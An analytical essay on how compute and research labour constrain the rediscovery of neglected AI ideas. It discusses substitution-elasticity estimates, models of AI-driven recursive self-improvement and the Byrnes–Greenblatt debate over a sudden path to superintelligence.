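A run of 10¹⁹ operations will still miss ideas that help only larger models. For example, it would have missed the corrected rule for choosing their size. Raising each run to 10²¹ operations would make the full set of pairs take as much compute as training Grok 4 a hundred times.

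### How far judgement could reduce the number of pairs

Pairing only the most promising ideas greatly reduces the number of pairs to test, since a tenth of the ideas make only a hundredth of the pairs. The forecaster in the earlier illustration, which judged 77 per cent of ideas correctly, would keep about 2,350 of the 10,000. These make 2.8 million pairs, an eighteenth of the original number, and include 59 per cent of the pairs in which both ideas are valuable. But the forecaster judges each idea alone, so it would probably have discarded both of the changes that made diffusion models work.

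A system that judged pairs directly would avoid this problem. If it were equally accurate and a pair had to pass five independent judgements, about 32,000 useless pairs would remain, and testing them would cost little more than $200,000. Requiring all five would also reject nearly three-quarters of the good pairs. Five copies of one model would not give independent judgements, so more useless pairs would remain in practice. Nobody has measured how well a model can tell which two failed ideas would work together.

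The laboratory could save more by pairing each old idea only with techniques that already work. Combining fifty widely used techniques with all 10,000 old ideas would take 500,000 runs and cost about $3 million. As each important new technique is published, testing it with the whole collection would cost another $67,000. This approach would find old ideas that needed something the field adopted later, a common pattern in the history of neural networks, but it would miss pairs in which both ideas are obscure.

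Putting many ideas into one network could take even less compute, because a network with twenty changes tests 190 pairs at once, but a single harmful change could hide a good pair. About a third of the changes in Zhao and colleagues' trial of transformer modifications made results worse. At that rate, fewer than one in a thousand networks with twenty changes would be free of harmful ones.

### Whether researchers can substitute for compute

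Economists have tried to measure how well extra research labour makes up for a shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe effective research effort F as a combination of research compute K and labour L:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ sets the weight of compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, adding labour brings effort closer to a limit that only more compute can raise. The next table shows the effect of giving a laboratory a hundred times as much labour and no more compute, when it starts with equal amounts of the two and they have equal weight.

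| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times |
| 0 | None |

The model of waits adds up the time each input takes, so it corresponds to σ = 0.5 and assumes fairly strong bottlenecks from the start. If clever experimental design can replace many experiments, the savings would be larger than the model estimates.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) changed their mix of compute and staff as prices changed between 2014 and 2024. A company that minimises its costs will shift towards compute as compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and σ measures how strongly it shifts. They found σ = 2.58, implying that labour and compute are good substitutes.

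They then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models:

number of experiments = x × (research compute) / (training compute)

The factor x measures how well researchers can extrapolate. If they can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. With this measure, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more large experiments.

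The second result is weaker than it looks. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant. Training compute is also on both sides of their equation, so the estimate of σ depends only on how headcount changed with relative prices once training compute is taken into account. The first result relies on the same assumption about research compute. Both results come from just 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu are cautious about which version to believe.

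The right choice may depend on the idea. For diffusion models on small images, the decisive experiment had a fixed size, and growing budgets soon allowed many such experiments. But people will believe some ideas only after a test near the size of the largest current model, and that test grows along with everybody's budget. More efficient training does not help with these ideas, since it reduces the compute needed for the test and for the largest model by the same factor. Better extrapolation would help, because a rise in x allows more useful experiments on the same chips.

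### Models of AI that speeds up its own development

Other models follow the whole loop in which better AI does better AI research. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = c·A^(1−β)·E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and c is a constant. If AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, E grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore speeds up if r = λ/β, the return to research effort, is greater than 1.

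Chan and colleagues cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of r for three areas of AI research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. The averages behind these estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality makes progress 31 per cent faster, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

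The estimates are very uncertain. The 90 per cent intervals for two of the three areas include values of r below 1, at which progress would gradually slow. A λ of 1.40 also means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, whereas most models assume that researchers partly duplicate each other's work. With λ = 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

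Compute is the larger uncertainty for delayed ideas. The calculation leaves it out, and Chan and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether it would be a bottleneck. The data behind r also come from years when compute grew fast, so some of the measured progress may have depended on that growth, as Gundlach and colleagues' scale-dependent improvements did.

If software progress became ten times faster, the illustrative three-year wait for complements would shrink to about four months. The total lag would barely change if the wait for compute stayed at four years, but training efficiency would also double every two weeks, so an experiment that was ten times too expensive would become affordable in about six weeks. Most of the benefit would therefore depend on whether the efficiency gains also worked for the neglected idea. They might not if its network was too different from the ones the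 automated researchers were improving.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much each improvement in AI must raise research productivity for acceleration to sustain itself without more chips or people. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Raising a model by one point takes about 15 per cent more training efficiency. Efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the paper assumes that 15 per cent more efficiency takes about 15 per cent more research effort. Acceleration therefore sustains itself if one extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

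They estimate the current figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive with Claude. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when its benefit was doubtful, so productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value even further below the threshold, but they also think the benefit per point is rising.

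A one-off speed-up can get an idea recognised sooner, even without a self-sustaining loop, so the more relevant part of Cunningham and colleagues' paper is its description of growth spurts. If training a model needs two processes and AI improves only one, the total resources required are the sum of both, and progress stalls once the improved process needs almost none. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as making models run faster, and less with new architectures. Many of the ideas with the longest delays were architectures or ways of training them, so a company's overall speed-up probably overstates how much faster it would recognise the next such idea.

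*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two separate requirements for sustained acceleration. AI has to take over research tasks fast enough, or the remaining human tasks will limit the pace of research. Each chip also has to do more and more of the work that AI has already taken over, because otherwise a fixed amount of computing is spread over ever more tasks. Each requirement is met if its return is above 1.

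| Requirement | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over more research tasks | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Doing more work per chip | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Both requirements held in 49 per cent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from past AI development. The model also includes only the chips that run AI researchers, not those needed for experiments and training, so it cannot determine how long an idea would wait for a large test.

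The post estimates that if AI did 90 per cent of research tasks and had unlimited chips, research effort could rise about 370-fold before the remaining human work stopped it rising further. The figure is so high partly because it assumes that every researcher moves to the remaining tenth of tasks. That assumption is doubtful if those tasks consist of choosing which ideas deserve a second look, because a good programmer is not necessarily a good judge of neglected ideas. Iyer, in *Does AI speed up research?*, similarly names research taste as the stage at which AI helps least. The post also describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which AI agents are like robots that can pick only the low apples. A second robot of the same height reaches no higher, so running an agent twice does not double the improvement.

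Companies could collect better evidence quite cheaply by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. Randomly assigning different amounts of AI labour and compute to research teams would be more convincing, though more expensive. To measure the effect on delayed ideas, the experiment should include tasks that require combining an old idea with a new technique, since tuning tasks would mostly measure progress on easy improvements.

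### A new approach that might need little compute

These models mostly extrapolate from today's methods. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that superintelligence will come from a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human cortex. He thinks a human-level system could be trained from scratch on about one gaming graphics card. He expects that once this approach does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take 0 to 30 more person-years of research and at most two years. In June 2025 he guessed that the approach would arrive in 5 to 25 years.

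If Byrnes is right, almost the whole delay is a search for missing ideas. Automated research would shorten it greatly if AI systems could find those ideas, but hardly at all otherwise. Byrnes expects language models to help only as search engines and programming libraries do. He compared the missing insight to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which could be elegant and still take people a very long time to find. A proof is easier to check than most research ideas, and so is a learning algorithm that trains on very little hardware, which is one reason for optimism about automation.

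In a footnote, Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s for each training run, which he thinks might take a couple of weeks. That comes to about 5 × 10²¹ operations, or $3,000 at the price used above. With the compute used to train Grok 4, a company could try 100,000 complete designs. But it would be hard to know which designs to try if incomplete versions gave no sign of being close.

One commenter on the essay thinks they would give such signs. Evolution built the brain through small changes, so each part was presumably useful when it appeared, and there might be twenty separate innovations to find. An automated search could then make progress one step at a time. Another commenter objects that steam engines also developed in small steps, yet someone copying a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Byrnes replies that a partial version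 could work without doing anything that language models cannot already do, so it would get little attention. In that case, a search that rewarded only benchmark scores would probably miss it.

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, disagrees with Byrnes about how sudden the change would be. He expects weaker and less efficient versions to come first, probably combined with language models and running on huge clusters. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a very large cluster to train a system that automated large parts of AI research. He estimates from the history of the Go program AlphaZero that going from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much compute.

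How long that step would take depends on how much computing is already in use. A company already using all its chips would wait about four to six years at 2.5-fold growth. Someone starting from a single gaming card could rent the extra computing immediately. Greenblatt's estimate therefore implies a long delay only if early versions are as inefficient as he expects.

Byrnes returned to the argument in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He estimates that improvements to the core learning method since the transformer have reduced the compute needed by at most a factor of about 10. This estimate excludes better data, faster code and ways of handling long texts. He infers that researchers usually get close to the best possible version of an approach fairly quickly. A comment on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objects that he leaves out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning,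 which let a small model match a much larger one trained without them. Byrnes regards the history of language models as weak evidence about a future approach.

If he is right about the transformer, a laboratory that retested 10,000 old ideas in one would find only modest improvements. The more valuable neglected ideas would belong to other kinds of learning system. To find them, the laboratory would have to build and tune each of those systems separately, so testing every idea once would cost far more than $67,000.
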